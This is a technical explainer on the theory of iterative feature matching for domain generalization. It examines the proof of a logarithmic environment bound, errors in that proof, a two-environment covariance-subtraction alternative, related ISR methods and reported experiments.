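With one new hospital per round, the final directions match in all the hospitals, so they satisfy the same equations that a joint match would impose. The whole gap between 33 and 7 hospitals comes from choosing the directions in stages. A joint match looks for the largest set of directions that satisfies the equations, which favors spurious directions that happen to satisfy them. Choosing in stages gives a smaller set that still contains every invariant direction.

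E hospitals allow at most E − 1 useful rounds. If the surviving directions match in hospitals 1 and 2, and also in hospitals 2 and 3, they must match in hospitals 1 and 3, so once a chain of comparisons links all the hospitals, further comparisons remove nothing. With six environments, the number in the largest of the image benchmarks mentioned earlier, the halving argument guarantees success for at most 31 spurious dimensions with one new environment per round, 7 with disjoint pairs, and 5 with one joint match. Style differences between image collections probably span many more dimensions than that.

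Reuse is more dangerous when it influences an earlier choice. Suppose IFM compares hospitals 1 and 2 but breaks ties by picking the match that also fits hospital 3 best. It would then choose x₂ + x₃ + x₄ or one of the other three bad mixtures, and hospital 3 would no longer remove it, even in a separate second round. The same problem arises if IFM uses the data to choose which hospitals to compare next and picks those on which the surviving directions already match well. Drawing the groups at random, as in the NeurIPS version, avoids this.

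End-to-end training of a neural network creates the same risk. In their image experiments, Chen and colleagues test a version of their method that matches a disjoint group of environments at each layer but trains all the layers together. Reducing the mismatch at the third layer therefore also changes the first layer's weights, so the first layer can adapt to environments that were meant to test it. Neither the halving argument nor the published theorem covers this case, because the method no longer chooses features in sequence.

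## How does the published proof reach the logarithmic bound, and what exactly does it prove?

The halving argument uses only the signs of eigenvalues. Chen and colleagues instead estimate the size of the mismatch between hospitals for every set of spurious directions that IFM could keep. This takes more hospitals per round, and the printed total grows with the square of log d_s. But it also shows that large sets of spurious directions fail the matching test by a wide margin, which the halving argument can't show.

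### The theorem and its lemmas

Theorem 4.1 adopts the smoothed covariance assumption and takes exact matching on unlimited data for granted. It states that if IFM uses

E_t = Ω̃(1)

environments in each round t, then with probability 1 − exp(−Ω(d_s)) it stops within O(log d_s) rounds and returns the invariant predictor w*. The probability is over the random noise matrices G_e. O(x) means at most a constant times x, and Ω(x) means at least a constant times x. The tilde means that the expression leaves out logarithmic factors, in this case factors in D, r and d_s.

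Lemma 5.1 puts those factors back. If every round uses

E_t = Ω( c·(log(D/d_s) + log d_s) )

environments, then with the same probability

r_t − r < (r_{t−1} − r + 1)/c

in every round, and the final features have no spurious part. Here r_t − r is the number of spurious directions that survive round t, and c is the factor by which we want that number to shrink. For the theorem, Chen and colleagues take c = 2. The inequality then allows at most half of the surviving directions, rounded down, to remain, which is the same reduction that the halving argument gets from two hospitals.

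Lemma 5.2 covers the first round. Take any whole number k from 2 to d_s/2, and suppose the round uses

E = Ω( (d_s − k)/(k − 1) · max{1, log(D/((k−1)d_s)), log(d_s/(k−1))} )

environments. Then with probability 1 − O(exp(−d_s)), no matrix Q with k orthonormal rows makes QΣ₂ᵉQᵀ the same in all of them. Ruling out matches with k spurious dimensions also rules out larger ones.

Corollary 5.3 extends this to later rounds. Suppose m spurious directions survive and form the rows of a fixed matrix V. The corollary replaces d_s − k in the formula with m − k and rules out k-dimensional matches among them for any k from 2 to m/2. As in the halving argument, the environments must be new.

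### Reducing the problem to spurious directions

A featurizer U can mix invariant and spurious features in the same row. Write US = [A, B], where A holds the weights that U puts on the invariant features and B holds the weights on the spurious ones. The covariance of the projected features in environment e is

AΣ₁Aᵀ + BΣ₂ᵉBᵀ

The first term is the same everywhere, so U matches exactly when BΣ₂ᵉBᵀ is the same everywhere.

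If B has rank k, its singular value decomposition is B = RΛQ, where R has orthonormal columns, Λ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, and Q has k orthonormal rows. R and Λ don't depend on the environment, so we can undo them, and U matches only if QΣ₂ᵉQᵀ is the same in every environment. The row (x₁ + s)/√2 from the earlier example, which puts weight on one invariant feature and one spurious mixture, has k = 1, and its Q picks out s alone.

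IFM always chooses the largest match, so it keeps the invariant directions in every round. The proof therefore only has to bound the size of a purely spurious match.

### The mismatch for one fixed projection

Chen and colleagues pair up the environments in a group: the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. For each pair, Δ is the difference between the two spurious covariances. They fix Q before looking at the noise and sum the squared off-diagonal entries of QΔQᵀ over all E/2 pairs. If this sum is positive, Q isn't a match.

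The entry in row i and column j has the form

a_ij + V_i·V_j − V′_i·V′_j

a_ij comes from the adversary's matrices M_e. V_i is the noise in the first hospital along the i-th row of Q, and V′_i is the noise in the second hospital along the same row. Each is a list of d_s independent standard normal numbers, and the lists for different rows are independent because the rows of Q are perpendicular.

The dot product of two such lists has mean zero and variance d_s, so the entry's expected square is a_ij² + 2d_s. Adding up the k(k − 1) off-diagonal entries in each of the E/2 pairs gives an expected total of

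A + E·k(k − 1)·d_s

where A is the sum of all the a_ij². The adversary can't lower this total, since A is never negative. With 32 spurious features, 12 hospitals and a 16-dimensional Q, the noise alone contributes 12 · 240 · 32 = 92,160.

The proof then has to show that the actual total rarely falls far below its expected value. This takes some work, because the entries aren't independent. Those in positions (1, 2) and (1, 3), for instance, both use V₁. Chen and colleagues use three tools:

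1. Decoupling replaces the second list in each dot product with an independent copy. An inequality due to de la Peña and Montgomery-Smith guarantees that large deviations of the original sum are not much more likely than somewhat smaller deviations of the new one.
2. A chi-squared bound controls the overall size of the copies. The sum of the squares of n standard normal numbers is usually close to n. Here n = Ekd_s, and the sum lies between n/2 and 13n/8 except with probability at most 2exp(−n/16).
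3. The Hanson–Wright inequality handles what is left. Once the copies are fixed, each row contributes a quadratic function of a single Gaussian list. The inequality shows that such a function stays near its mean unless a few directions dominate it.

To rule out dominant directions, the proof uses a standard bound on how much a Gaussian matrix can stretch any vector. For a pair of hospitals, the stretch factor is at most about 3.4√d_s, except with probability at most 2exp(−d_s/2). The bound comes from the lecture notes *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*, which also cover decoupling and the covering argument used in the next step.

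For one fixed Q, the mismatch is at least a constant fraction of its expected value, except with probability about exp(−c₈·E·k(k − 1)), where c₈ is an unspecified positive constant.

### Covering all projections

IFM chooses Q after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for every Q at once. There are infinitely many, and even if the bound is unlikely to fail for any one Q, the sum of those failure probabilities may not be small. Chen and colleagues therefore cover the set of all Q with a finite net, a list of matrices such that every Q is close to one on the list. The distance between Q and Q* is the size of QᵀQ − Q*ᵀQ*, which depends only on the directions the matrices keep, not on the order or rotation of their rows.

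A net with spacing ε needs at most (c₃√k/ε)^(k(d_s − k)) matrices. The exponent is the number of adjustable numbers in a k-dimensional subspace, the same count that appeared in the analysis of joint matching. A union bound then adds up the failure probabilities over the net. The sum is small if

c₈·E·k(k − 1) > k(d_s − k)·log(c₃√k/ε)

Dividing both sides by k(k − 1) gives the fraction (d_s − k)/(k − 1) in Lemma 5.2. So the proof is a quantitative version of comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns, and the logarithm comes from using the net.

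With 32 spurious features and k = 16, the exponent is 256, so if c₃√k/ε were 10, the net could contain 10²⁵⁶ matrices. But each additional hospital multiplies every matrix's failure probability by exp(−240c₈), so about 2.5/c₈ hospitals are enough to offset the size of the net.

The spacing must be fine enough that moving from a matrix on the list to a neighbouring Q can't erase the mismatch. The change in the mismatch depends on the size of Δ, and therefore on the bound D. Larger covariances require a finer net, but D affects the number of environments only through log D. Even with D = 0, the noise has variances of order d_s, which require the term log(d_s/(k − 1)).

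### An error in the comparison step

The appendix to the 2021 version makes a mistake when it compares Q with its neighbour on the net. Chen and colleagues write

‖QΔQᵀ‖ = ‖ΔQᵀQ‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is false in general. Suppose there are two spurious features whose variances are the same in two hospitals, but whose covariance is 1 higher in the first. Then Δ has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it. If Q = (1, 0), IFM keeps only the first feature, which matches perfectly, so ‖QΔQᵀ‖ = 0. But ‖ΔQᵀQ‖ = 1.

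The right-hand side also includes the covariances between the features that Q keeps and those it discards, which don't have to match. It is therefore never smaller than the true mismatch and can be much larger, so a lower bound on it doesn't give the lower bound on the true mismatch that the proof requires.

The repair is short. Let P = QᵀQ, the projection onto the directions that Q keeps, and let P* be the projection for a neighbour Q*. Then ‖QΔQᵀ‖ = ‖PΔP‖, and

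PΔP − P*ΔP* = PΔ(P − P*) + (P − P*)ΔP*

Projections never lengthen a vector, so the size of the difference is at most twice the norm of Δ times the distance between Q and Q*. The printed proof omits the factor of two. Halving the spacing of the net corrects this and changes only the unspecified constants. The proof for later rounds contains the same false equality and can be repaired the same way.

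Three smaller points also need correcting, though none changes the form of the bound:

- The formal version of Lemma 5.2 claims a lower bound on the off-diagonal entries alone, while the net argument only controls the sum over all entries. With a single pair of hospitals, the stronger claim fails, because rotating the rows of Q to the eigenvectors of QΔQᵀ makes every off-diagonal entry zero. The sum over all entries is enough, since an exact match requires all of them to be zero.
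- The decoupling inequality requires the new sum to stay within a small fraction of its mean, on both sides. The appendix checks only that it doesn't fall below about a quarter of its expected value. The same concentration bounds give the stricter statement with worse constants.
- The failure probability includes a term of order exp(−d_s/2), which the appendix bounds by a multiple of exp(−d_s). The theorem's exp(−Ω(d_s)) allows for either.

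### The last one or two directions

The main argument fails when it has to rule out just one spurious direction. A Q with one row has no off-diagonal entries, so k(k − 1) is zero and the bound rules nothing out. Chen and colleagues therefore handle the end of the algorithm separately, using the last group of three hospitals described earlier. If only one spurious direction is left, two hospitals are enough.

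The published proof omits the case where exactly three directions survive. Corollary 5.3 doesn't apply there because it requires k to be at least 2 and at most half the number of surviving directions, and the separate lemmas cover only one or two surviving directions. The halving argument handles this case with one more pair of hospitals, which leaves at most one direction.

### Counting the environments

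The two logarithms in Lemma 5.1 add up to log D, so the lemma, taken literally, would require almost no environments when D is close to 1. Lemma 5.2 takes the maximum instead of the sum, which is the sensible reading. A round then needs on the order of max(log d_s, log D) environments.

IFM runs for about log d_s rounds, and the paper's lemma includes a logarithmic factor in the number of environments each round uses. If D is at most some power of d_s, the printed proof therefore gives a total of order (log d_s)² environments, rather than the O(log d_s) claimed in the title and abstract. In the NeurIPS version, Chen and colleagues get O(log d_s) by writing that each round uses O(1) environments, which omits the lemma's logarithmic factor. The theorem's Õ notation hides that factor.

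Corollary 5.3 allows a finer count of environments, since early rounds need fewer than late ones. When a round must remove half of the 1,024 spurious features, log(d_s/(k − 1)) is about log 2. When four directions are left and k = 2, it is log 1,024. The table adds up the requirement over the rounds that halve the spurious directions until two are left. The totals do not depend on D, under the assumption that the adversary's variances are at most d_s.

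| Spurious features | Corollary 5.3, in multiples of an unspecified constant | Halving argument, number of hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | about 61 | 22 |
| 1,048,576 | about 222 | 42 |

Squaring the number of features doubles a bound proportional to log d_s and quadruples one proportional to (log d_s)². It multiplies the first count by 3.6 and the second by 1.9. So the finer count is smaller by a constant factor but is still of order (log d_s)².

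Changing the shrinking factor barely helps either. With a factor of c, the number of rounds is proportional to 1/log c and the number of environments per round is proportional to c. The total is therefore proportional to c/log c, which is smallest near c = 2.7 and only about 6% lower there than at c = 2.

The constants in the first column come from several inequalities whose constants the appendix doesn't specify. We therefore can't determine from the published theorem whether 32 spurious features require ten hospitals or ten thousand. The main O(log d_s) bound is still correct for exact matching, since the halving argument proves it with two hospitals per round.

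### How likely is failure?

Theorem 4.1 states that the failure probability falls exponentially with d_s. The proof supports this in the first round, where the net argument bounds the failure probability by about exp(−k(d_s − k)), and k(d_s − k) is at least d_s for all but the smallest problems. In later rounds, the exponent is k(m − k) times a logarithm, where m is the number of surviving directions. With m = 4 and k = 2, that is a multiple of log d_s, so the bound is only a power of 1/d_s. The appendix nevertheless states a bound of exp(−d_s) for every round and treats the rest of the argument as identical.

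A sharper proof could not fix this, because the formal version of Corollary 5.3 states that the mismatch is large as well as nonzero. For a Q with two rows, the matrix QVΔVᵀQᵀ has three distinct entries. With some fixed probability p, all three are small compared with their typical size, so the probability that this happens in all E/2 pairs is about p^(E/2). If E is proportional to log d_s, this is again a power of 1/d_s, far larger than exp(−d_s) when d_s is large. Reducing it to exp(−d_s) would take a number of hospitals proportional to d_s, which IFM is meant to avoid.

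The conclusion of Theorem 4.1 still holds, because it only needs the mismatch to be nonzero. The halving argument shows that, under the smoothed covariance assumption, the mismatch is nonzero with probability one in every round. The theorem's probability is therefore lower than necessary for exact matching, but too high for the margin in late rounds.

### The mismatch margin

The halving argument shows that a match in too many dimensions can't be exact, but it doesn't limit how close to exact the match can be. Suppose four spurious directions remain, and the difference matrix of a pair of hospitals has eigenvalues 3, 0.001, −0.001 and −3. The largest exact match has two dimensions. The two directions with tiny eigenvalues, together with an equal mixture of the other two, match to within 0.001, so an algorithm with a tolerance of 0.01 would keep three of the four dimensions.

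The published proof limits such near misses. With the repair above, it shows that for a suitable constant c₂ and for every Q with k orthonormal rows,

Σ ‖QΔQᵀ‖² > c₂·E·k(k − 1)·d_s

where the sum runs over the pairs of hospitals in the group. Any tolerance below the right-hand side still rejects every k-dimensional set of spurious directions. This matters as soon as hospitals have limited records, because estimated covariances never match exactly and IFM has to accept small differences.

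The margin is large in absolute terms but becomes harder to detect as the number of spurious features grows. The typical difference in one covariance is about √(2d_s), or 45 with 1,000 spurious features. The noise also gives each direction a variance of about 1,000, so the difference is only 4.5% of the variance. With a million features it is 0.14%. A safe tolerance can't be calculated from the margin because the constant c₂ is unknown.

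The margin also applies to Q, which is purely spurious, whereas the featurizer that IFM uses may put only a small weight on spurious features. Suppose S is the identity matrix, and a row of U puts a weight of 0.1 on a spurious direction and nearly 1 on an invariant one. Any difference in variance along the spurious direction then shrinks by a factor of 100, and its square by 10,000. Such a row could pass a test that the spurious direction alone would fail. In the two-feature example at the start, a relative weight of 0.1 on the spurious feature reduced accuracy from 84.1% to 78.7% after the flip.

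There are r + d_s dimensions in total, and d_s of them are spurious, so any featurizer with r + k rows must contain at least k purely spurious directions, to which the full margin applies. An approximate version of IFM can therefore rely on the margin to reduce the number of dimensions at the promised rate, at least until few directions remain, but the r features left at the end may still be partly spurious.

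The algorithm leaves no margin in its last step. Suppose two spurious directions survive out of an original 1,000, and the last group has three hospitals. The first two hospitals have equal variances along at most two directions. In the third hospital, the noise along each of these directions has a standard deviation of about 45. Depending on the adversary's matrices, the probability that the third variance comes within 0.45 of the other two along at least one direction can be as high as about 1.6%. With a fourth hospital, which would also have to come that close, the maximum falls to about 0.01%. Three hospitals are enough for the theorem, which doesn't account for near misses, but a developer with estimated covariances would want a larger last group.

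## If two environments are enough in this model, what does the logarithmic result show?

In an appendix they added in November 2021, Chen and colleagues describe a second algorithm, which finds the invariant predictor from two hospitals, however many spurious features there are. One hospital is never enough, so two is the minimum. The logarithm in Theorem 4.1 therefore comes from feature matching, and the problem itself can be solved with fewer hospitals.

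### Subtracting two covariances

The algorithm uses only the sick patients from the two hospitals:

1. Subtract one hospital's covariance matrix from the other's to get the difference matrix D.
2. Find the eigenvectors of D with nonzero eigenvalues. These span the spurious directions.
3. Project the sick patients' mean and covariance onto the remaining directions, which gives μ′ and Σ′.
4. Return the classifier w = Σ′⁺μ′, where Σ′⁺ inverts Σ′ on the remaining directions and is zero on the others.

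Suppose the learner observes X₁ = Z₁ + Z₂ and X₂ = Z₁ − Z₂. The invariant feature Z₁ has mean 1 and variance 1. The spurious feature Z₂ has mean 2, with variance 4 in hospital A and 1 in hospital B. Both measurements have variance 5 in A and 2 in B, and the covariance between them is −3 in A and 0 in B. So the rows of D are (3, −3) and (−3, 3), and D has eigenvalue 6 along (1, −1) and eigenvalue 0 along (1, 1).

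The algorithm removes the direction (1, −1). This projection changes the mean in hospital A from (3, −1) to (1, 1). Every entry of Σ′ is 1. The classifier is w = (0.5, 0.5), so its score is (X₁ + X₂)/2 = Z₁. This is the invariant predictor, and its accuracy is 84.1% before and after the flip.

Theorem C.1 states that the algorithm always returns w* under the smoothed covariance assumption. The proof has three steps. Let A and B be the columns of S that correspond to the invariant and spurious features.

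1. The invariant part cancels in the subtraction, so D = BΔBᵀ, where Δ is the difference between the spurious covariances. If Δ is invertible, the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span exactly the columns of B.
2. The classifier lies in the remaining directions, so Bᵀw = 0 and the spurious features get no weight.
3. Projecting the data leaves MZ₁, where M is A without its component along B. M has rank r because S is invertible, so the projection keeps all the information in Z₁. The formula in step 4 of the algorithm then gives Z₁ the weights Σ₁⁻¹μ₁, as the definition of w* requires.

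Chen and colleagues assume without proof that Δ is invertible. The determinant argument from the halving proof justifies this assumption by showing that, with probability one, Δ has no zero eigenvalues.

### A stricter test than matching

Matching keeps a featurizer U if UDUᵀ = 0. Subtraction keeps U only if UD = 0, which means that the projected features' covariance with every original measurement, including the ones that U discards, must also be the same in both environments.

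In the earlier example, the spurious mixture s = (x₂ + x₃)/√2 had variance 2.5 in hospitals 1 and 2, so it survived the first round of IFM. But its covariance with x₂ is 2.83 in hospital 1 and 0.71 in hospital 2. Because these covariances differ, subtraction rejects s immediately, leaving only x₁.

With 32 spurious features, a spurious direction has 31 adjustable numbers. Matching a pair of hospitals imposes only one equation on those numbers, which leaves many solutions. Subtraction imposes 32 equations.

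Subtraction also works with more than two hospitals if we subtract the first hospital's covariance from each of the others, square the differences and add up the squares. The squares can't cancel each other, so the sum has a zero eigenvalue only along directions where every difference matrix has one.

With exact covariances, this version succeeds on any set of hospitals where IFM succeeds. Suppose it fails because some spurious direction u has Du = 0 for every pair of hospitals. Adding u to a match then always gives another match, by the same argument that protects the invariant directions, so the largest match contains u in every round and IFM never removes it. The reverse is not true, as the table shows for 1,000 spurious features:

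| Shift between hospitals | Hospitals IFM needs | Hospitals subtraction needs |
|---|---|---|
| Same change of variance in every direction | 2 | 2 |
| Random noise in every direction | Up to 20 | 2 |
| Five extra directions per hospital | About 400 | 200 |

### Invariant-feature subspace recovery

Wang, Si, Li and Zhao developed a closely related approach, ISR, at about the same time in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*. Its two versions find the spurious directions in different ways, remove them and then train a classifier on the remaining features with ERM.

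ISR-Mean, the means-only method described earlier, needs d_s + 1 hospitals with affinely independent spurious means, so that each additional hospital contributes a new direction of variation. It needs no condition on the covariances.

Like Algorithm 2, ISR-Cov removes the directions in which two hospitals' covariances differ. Its proof uses the equal-noise model of Rosenfeld and colleagues and requires two hospitals with different noise levels, but it places no condition on the means. Both versions require an invertible S and take the number of invariant dimensions as given.

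Neither paper's assumptions contain the other's, although Wang and colleagues write that the algorithm of Chen and colleagues rests on stricter ones. The smoothed model excludes the special case of equal noise in every spurious feature, but otherwise allows covariances of any shape. Both proofs need only one pair of hospitals with an invertible Δ.

Wang and colleagues tested ISR on simulated data with five invariant and five spurious features, 10,000 examples per environment and 50 repetitions. When the noise levels differed, ISR-Cov matched the best invariant classifier with only two environments. When the noise levels were equal, both ISR methods needed six, and IRM and the other methods needed more.

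The 2023 extension, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, also covers regression, where the target is a number such as blood pressure. ISR-Regression needs d_s + 1 environments. It assumes that the target and each spurious feature are exact linear functions of the invariant features, with the spurious features' coefficients varying between environments. The covariance between invariant and spurious features therefore also changes between environments, so subtracting covariances would fail and the method uses only means.

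### Is subtraction too brittle to matter?

Chen and colleagues say they aim to justify distribution matching and investigate why it may outperform ERM and IRM, rather than to solve one data model. In the NeurIPS version, they call the two-environment algorithm "extremely brittle" and say that it relies on specific aspects of the model, "such as Gaussianity". They add that it can't be extended to other settings, whereas practitioners regularly apply feature matching to real datasets and many kinds of models.

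Subtraction doesn't need Gaussian features, because the identity D = BΔBᵀ holds for any distribution with finite variances, as long as the invariant and spurious features are uncorrelated given the label. Only the last step, w = Σ′⁺μ′, relies on the Gaussian assumption to give the best classifier, and we can replace it with ERM, as ISR does. IFM also ends with ERM, so non-Gaussian features affect subtraction and IFM equally.

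One simulation by Wang and colleagues tests this indirectly. It imitates the cows and camels example, with a background that matches the animal in 90% to 100% of cases. For each animal, the background features form two separate clusters, so their distribution is far from Gaussian. With few environments, both ISR methods still matched the best invariant classifier.

ISR-Cov's success may have been luck, though. Only one spurious direction shifts, so nine of the ten eigenvalues would be zero with exact covariances, and ISR-Cov has to choose five of those nine directions, four of which are spurious and carry no information about the animal. It probably chose correctly because the simulation makes the invariant features 50 times smaller than the spurious ones, so the estimated covariances of the invariant features differ least between environments.

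The brittleness objection is stronger when D is only approximately low-rank. In theory, D has r zero eigenvalues and d_s nonzero ones. With real data, those r eigenvalues are only close to zero, and the method has to distinguish them from the smallest spurious eigenvalues.

In the smoothed model, some spurious eigenvalues are very close to zero. Suppose there are 1,000 spurious features and the hospitals differ only through the random noise. Random matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalues of Δ range from about −3,300 to 3,300 and are spaced about 3 apart near zero, so the one closest to zero typically has a magnitude of about 1. That magnitude stays about the same as the number of features grows, while the largest eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of features.

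A small disturbance along such a direction greatly reduces accuracy. Suppose the covariance between an invariant feature x₁ and a spurious feature x₂ differs by 0.5 between two hospitals. If the variance of x₂ differs by 100, the smallest eigenvector puts a weight of only about −0.005 on x₂. If it differs by 1, the eigenvector is 0.92·x₁ − 0.38·x₂. Suppose also that x₁ has mean 1 and variance 1 in both hospitals, while x₂ has mean 2 in both and variance 2 in one and 1 in the other. A classifier using the second eigenvector is then 57% accurate in one hospital and 56% in the other, compared with 84.1% for x₁ alone.

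IFM handles nearly zero eigenvalues better than subtraction does. It can keep the corresponding directions in the first round because it tests them again on new hospitals, where the variance along a direction chosen in advance typically differs by about 63. But subtraction gets the same protection with only a few more hospitals. With two separate pairs, a spurious direction looks invariant only if it is nearly unchanged in both. Under the same assumptions, the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of D₁² + D₂² on the spurious features is about 470, up from about 1 with one pair. Most of the brittleness therefore comes from using the minimum number of hospitals.

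Wang and colleagues recommend a similar remedy when two hospitals have almost the same noise level. They apply ISR-Cov to several pairs and average the subspaces. This works if every pair shifts all the spurious directions. If each pair shifts only a few, ISR-Cov chooses each subspace largely arbitrarily from the unshifted directions. Adding the squared difference matrices avoids that choice because it combines the evidence from all the pairs before selecting any directions.

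**Dependence between features.** Subtraction fails if the covariance between invariant and spurious features varies from one hospital to another, because an invariant direction no longer satisfies UD = 0. Matching can still accept that direction, since it ignores covariances with the discarded features. Suppose x₁ has variance 1 everywhere, and x₂ varies as follows:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
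|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of x₂ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Covariance of x₁ and x₂ | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |

No direction passes the subtraction test, even for hospitals A and B alone. A joint match over all three hospitals keeps only x₁. IFM does not necessarily share this advantage, because in a first round on A and B it could keep x₂ − x₁ instead, as shown earlier. Its theorem also assumes that the features are independent.

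Suppose a scanner multiplies the signal Z₁ by a gain Z₂, and the learner observes X₁ = Z₁·Z₂ and X₂ = Z₂. A neural network could recover Z₁ by dividing X₁ by X₂, and Z₁ satisfies the matching condition because its distribution is the same everywhere. But the covariance of Z₁ with X₁ is the variance of Z₁ times the average gain. If the average gain is 2 in one hospital and 3 in another, the correct feature fails the stricter subtraction condition. So the matching condition extends to some nonlinear settings where the subtraction condition fails, although the IFM theorem doesn't cover those settings.

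Wang and colleagues applied ISR to images and text, so the claim that subtraction can't be extended is too strong. They trained a neural network as usual, took the features from its hidden layers, and replaced its last layer with an ISR classifier. In the Waterbirds dataset, which combines photos of birds with land or water backgrounds, the two backgrounds were the environments. The other datasets were CelebA (hair colour in photos of celebrities, with gender as the environment) and MultiNLI (whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, with the presence of negation words as the environment).

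The table gives the accuracy on the worst group, meaning the combination of label and environment where the classifier does worst, for networks trained with ERM:

| Dataset | Original last layer | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |

The gains were uneven. ISR-Cov lowered the average accuracy on CelebA from 95.1% to 90.1%. For networks already trained to do well on the worst group, ISR changed the worst-group accuracy by −0.4 to +2.7 points. On features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, ISR-Mean raised the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 53.0% to 71.8%, but ISR-Cov reached only 55.8%.

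These datasets also differ from a collection of hospitals because the environment label is the spurious attribute itself, so someone has to identify the misleading feature and label it for at least some of the images. The theorems don't apply to the network's features. Still, the results show that a practitioner can use subtraction on top of a neural network. Chen and colleagues did not include their two-environment algorithm in their experiments, so they have no measurements to support their claim that it is more brittle than IFM.

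### Does the theorem justify feature matching as practised?

Chen and colleagues claim that their theorem justifies feature matching in general, and it supports part of that claim. It shows that, in their model, matching in rounds finds the invariant features with far fewer environments than IRM needs.

But subtraction beats IRM by an even wider margin in the same model. Subtraction and IFM both use the full covariance matrices, while IRM's test uses only the ratio of a feature's mean to its variance. The gap between IRM and IFM therefore shows that the extra information in the covariances is useful, but not that feature matching is the right way to use it.

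The logarithmic bound also depends on matching in rounds. CORAL makes a single joint match. The number of environments that guarantees success for a joint match grows linearly with the number of spurious dimensions, even when the method also matches the means.

Training the classifier at the same time can make matters worse. In the earlier example with three spurious features, four mixtures had variance 9 in all three hospitals, including x₂ + x₃ + x₄ and x₂ + x₃ − x₄. Each spurious feature has mean 2, so the first mixture has mean 6 and the second has mean 2. Both pass the matching test, but they do different amounts of harm when a classifier combines them with x₁:

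| Mixture used with x₁ | Training accuracy | Accuracy after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ + x₃ + x₄ | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| x₂ + x₃ − x₄ | 88.5% | 67.8% |

A method that matches features without using the classification loss does not favour either mixture. CORAL's loss favours the first because that mixture predicts the label better in training. Joint training therefore selects the matching spurious mixture that harms prediction most when the means reverse.

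The theorem could still be a useful model of CORAL if real networks behaved as though they matched features in rounds, for example because each layer discards some spurious directions before the next layer. Chen and colleagues suggest this analogy but don't prove it.

The theorem also does not explain why matching methods do well on existing benchmarks. With the three training styles of PACS, the halving argument guarantees success for at most three spurious dimensions, even if IFM reuses environments. The styles probably differ in far more dimensions, so if CORAL beats ERM on such data, it is probably for a reason the theorem does not cover.

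## What did the experiments find, and what changes with limited data?

Chen and colleagues tested IFM on simulated Gaussian data and several versions of CORAL on altered images of handwritten digits. Feature matching beat ERM and IRM in both tests when all the methods had the same number of training environments. But they chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the test environments, which a developer can't do in practice, and they built both datasets to fit the invariance assumption. The experiments used limited samples, which the theorem doesn't cover. A rough calculation shows that 1,000 records per environment are enough to detect most spurious directions in the Gaussian test, but the number of records has to grow in proportion to the number of spurious features.

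### The Gaussian test

The simulated data follow the model closely. They have three invariant features, each with mean 1 and variance 1, and 32 spurious ones. In every environment, the spurious means come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 10, and the spurious covariance is G_eG_eᵀ, with no adversarial part. Each environment has 1,000 examples, and the number of environments ranges from 3 to 15. The test environments reverse the spurious means, and the invariant predictor would have an accuracy of Φ(√3), or 95.8%, in all of them.

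All the methods use linear predictors. CORAL's penalty is the average squared difference in class means and covariances between consecutive environments. A variant, CORAL+ON, adds a penalty that pushes the rows of the featurizer towards being orthonormal. IFM uses both penalties and adds the classification loss only at the end. Chen and colleagues tested IFM with one layer and with three, with each layer matching either all the environments or its own separate group.

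IFM had the highest test accuracy for a given number of environments. It improved on CORAL, which needed far fewer environments than ERM and IRM. Chen and colleagues plot these accuracies but don't list the numbers or discuss how much of IFM's lead over CORAL comes from the orthonormality penalty alone.

The set-up is fairly favorable to ERM, because the spurious means vary around zero and partly cancel when ERM pools the environments. The average spurious mean over E environments has a standard deviation of √(10/E) per feature, which falls from 1.8 with three environments to 0.8 with 15.

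Matching a separate group at each layer was almost as accurate as matching all the environments at every layer. The theory predicts the opposite order. The table applies the earlier equation counts to this test, with exact matching of means and covariances and the environments split evenly among three rounds:

| Environments | Spurious directions left by one joint match, at most | Spurious directions left by three separate rounds, at most |
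|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 32 |
| 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

With three environments, each round uses only one, so there is nothing to compare. With six or more, using different environments in each round gives the better guarantee, and repeating a comparison on the same environments adds nothing to matching them jointly. If matching on all environments in every layer still did slightly better, sampling error is a likely reason, since each layer then averages over three times as much data.

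### Handwritten digits with a row of noise

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Chen and colleagues divided 60,000 of these images into 12 groups and used 90% of each group for training and the rest for testing. They then added a row of 28 noise pixels to every image, as an artificial version of the grass behind the cows.

Each digit has its own signature of 28 random numbers, which stays the same in all 12 training environments. In training, the extra row is the correct digit's signature plus Gaussian noise, whose covariance G_eG_eᵀ differs between environments. In the test environments, the row is the signature of a randomly chosen digit plus noise with a new covariance. The row therefore no longer helps to identify the image, which makes this a milder test than reversing the correlation.

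The classifiers are neural networks with one to six layers. Chen and colleagues ran CORAL at several layers instead of IFM, because matching without the classification loss could keep features unrelated to the digits. For example, the corners of MNIST images are always blank, so 24 corner pixels match perfectly across environments but don't help classification. One version matches features across all the environments at every layer, and another uses a separate group of environments at each layer.

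The table shows test accuracy for three networks, with the standard deviation over five runs. The column headings give the number of features in each layer.

| Method | 24 | 128, 50, 24 | 24, 24, 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.6% ± 0.4 | 56.0% ± 0.6 | 62.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 59.0% ± 0.2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 62.3% ± 1.0 |
| CORAL, last layer only | 69.1% ± 1.0 | 65.2% ± 1.0 | 67.2% ± 0.4 |
| CORAL, separate group at each layer | 69.1% ± 1.0 | 75.5% ± 1.0 | 70.6% ± 0.9 |
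| CORAL, all environments at every layer | 69.1% ± 1.0 | 77.9% ± 0.4 | 70.4% ± 0.9 |

The three versions of CORAL have the same accuracy in the first column because that network has only one layer to match. In the 128-50-24 network, matching at the last layer adds 9.2 points to ERM's accuracy, and matching all the environments at every layer adds another 12.7. A network of this size usually classifies about 97% of ordinary MNIST digits correctly, so even the best version of CORAL closes only about half of the gap between ERM and a network that ignores the noise.

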